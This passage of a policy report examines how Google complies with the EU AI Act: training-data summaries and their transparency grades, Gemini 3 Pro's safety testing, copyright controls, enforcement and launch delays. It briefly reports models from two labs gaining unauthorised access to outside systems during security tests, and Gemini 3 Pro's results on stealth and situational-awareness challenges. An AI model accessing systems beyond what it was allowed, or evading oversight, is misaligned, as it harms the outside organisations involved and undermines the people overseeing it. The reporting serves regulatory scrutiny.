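The document covers the "Gemini 3 Pro family", which runs from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash and includes image models. It confirms that Google trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps, subject to its privacy policy and to consent where the law requires it. It also says that some private datasets cover educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics, and that Google used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data.

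The parts on public datasets and websites are much less detailed. The template asks for the names of large public datasets, but Google wrote that its datasets come from sectors such as education, government, law and research. It gave nearly the same answer for the top 10% of scraped domains. For the period of data collection, it gave only the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025.

Google may have legitimately omitted the dataset names, because the template requires them only for datasets above a certain share of the total. Google does not say whether any of its datasets exceeded that share. This threshold doesn't explain the missing domains, since any company that scrapes the web has a top 10% of domains.

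### How Google's summary compares with others

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have been collecting these summaries and grading them from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete and detailed enough. The usefulness grade reflects whether people such as rightsholders can find the document and use it to exercise their rights. As of January 2026, the researchers had found only five.

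By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries of training data and graded 38 of them, according to its paper *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab thought another 20 models should have had a summary, not counting older models with a 2027 deadline. Typical grades were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider, including Google, had said which specific websites it crawled.

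The researchers also criticised Google for using one document for a whole family of models, even where the models and their training differ significantly. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for related models, and these often show important differences. Google justifies its single document by saying that every later model in the family is based on Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers accept, in discussing OpenAI, that a derived model may not need its own summary unless it differs significantly from the original. But Google's document doesn't show what data Google added for, say, an image model.

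*GPAI Training Transparency*, a later count on the AI Accountability Lab's website, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Google accounts for 14 of the 46, more than any other company.

| Company | Model graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Company's models listed as lacking a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | 0 |
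| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | 6 |

The figure of 14 may be too high, because the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary and one entry appears to be Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names in its family document. Google also releases many models, and the list includes robotics models and the video generator Veo 3.1. Even so, by this count Google is missing many summaries, while Meta, which refused to sign the code, is missing none.

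Google's grades for Gemini 3 Pro are a little better than Meta's and about the same as xAI's. The lab also singled out xAI for not mentioning, in its summary for Grok, the removal of child sexual abuse material from the training data. Google writes only that its process "may" involve such filtering. The lab criticised similar wording in Microsoft's summary because it leaves readers unsure whether the company did anything.

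Two developers much smaller than Google have produced better summaries. The French company Pleias got A+ on both measures, and the Swiss AI Initiative got A and A+ for its Apertus model.

### What Google has published on safety and copyright

The Gemini 3 Pro model card reports tests for most of the dangers that the code's safety chapter covers. Google concluded from the results that the model had reached none of the company's "critical capability levels", the points at which Google considers a model able to cause severe harm without further protection.

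The model came closest to posing a serious risk in cybersecurity. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set, enough to reach Google's early-warning threshold, but could not complete any of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind found that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information, but generally nothing new or complete enough to help an attacker significantly. In exploratory tests relevant to loss of control, the model solved three of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and one of four on stealth.

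Google ran these tests under its own Frontier Safety Framework, and the card doesn't mention the code, so it can't show whether signing changed anything. The framework and Model Report that Google has to send to the AI Office would be better evidence, but providers submit those through a platform that the European Commission keeps confidential. Outsiders therefore have no good way to check whether Google is following the most demanding chapter of the code.

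On copyright, Google says it obeys robots.txt and links to a public list of its crawlers. It also offers publishers a control called Google-Extended. Websites can use it to refuse Google permission to train the Gemini models behind its Gemini apps and enterprise platform on their content, or to use that content to support answers in those products. Google's description of the control does not list the AI features in Google Search.

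In December 2025 the Commission opened a separate competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI. One issue is whether publishers can keep their content out of AI answers on the search page without losing access to Google's search traffic. The code's clause on search rankings only encourages companies to act, but competition law binds Google whether or not it follows the code.

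Google and the other signatories also meet in the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply the code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained that companies can monitor a model's risks after release partly by analysing how people use it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider releasing a less safe model if a competitor has already released an unsafe one. The AI Office said companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. This limit is important because a loose reading would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Participants also discussed the crawler information that signatories must give rightsholders. Google's public list of crawlers provides some of this information.

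### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents from a provider, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

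In July 2026, the European Commission adopted procedural rules that require it to notify a company of its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing before fining it. The company can also see the evidence in the file, with other firms' business secrets removed.

The AI Office has set up several ways for people and companies to give it information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for firms that build products on another company's model and suspect that company of breaking the rules. Google employees could use the first, and businesses that build on Gemini could use the second.

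The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Under the AI Act, a request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*).

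More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The code listed 22 signatories at the time, including xAI, so at least nine of the companies contacted had not signed.

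The Commission also sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send these requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

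It is not publicly known whether Google received either kind of request. The Commission named no companies, and Google did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked. Google had published a summary for its main models in July, but the AI Accountability Lab's list suggests that other Google models still lacked one. A company that got no safety questions may have already answered such questions in private.

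The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). They followed two admissions in July. OpenAI said its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

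By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The answer will matter to Google too, because it tests its own models for hacking ability.

### Have the rules delayed Gemini?

Walker had warned of slower approvals, but Gemini 3 Pro reached the EU market less than a month after its release. Its model card gives November 2025 as the release date, and Google gives the same month for its arrival in the EU. Individual products built on the model could still have arrived later.

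This comparison would miss a delay that affected everyone. If Google had postponed the worldwide launch to finish a risk assessment for the AI Office, Europeans and Americans would still have received the model at the same time.

The broadest evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It examined 375 language-model releases by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

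The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each. They tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of them. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies train on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays or non-releases. In the first five months of 2026, when the Act's duties for new models already applied, every publicly released model in the study reached the EU on time.

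The UK is a useful comparison because its data protection rules are similar to the EU's but it has no AI Act. The researchers attributed the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how data protection law applies to language models. The code addresses neither problem, so Google could not have avoided such delays by refusing to sign.

The study doesn't settle the matter. It covers only ten months in which the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies also cite the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest digital platforms, as a reason for late launches. She expects the effects of that law and the AI Act to become clearer in the coming years.

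The researchers suggested that US national security policy might now restrict European access to AI models more than EU regulation does. Companies have released some powerful models only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in 2026.

### What the AI omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act for the first time, through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, including conformity assessments, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not change Articles 53 or 55, so Google's duties as a provider of general-purpose models stayed the same.

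The Commission lost its power under Article 56 to give a code "general validity", so it can no longer use that power to extend the code to companies that refused to sign, such as Meta.

The change that affects Google most made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Google will therefore deal with one regulator for the Gemini app and the AI features in Search, instead of authorities in 27 countries. When the AI Office supervises these systems, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU and copy its records.
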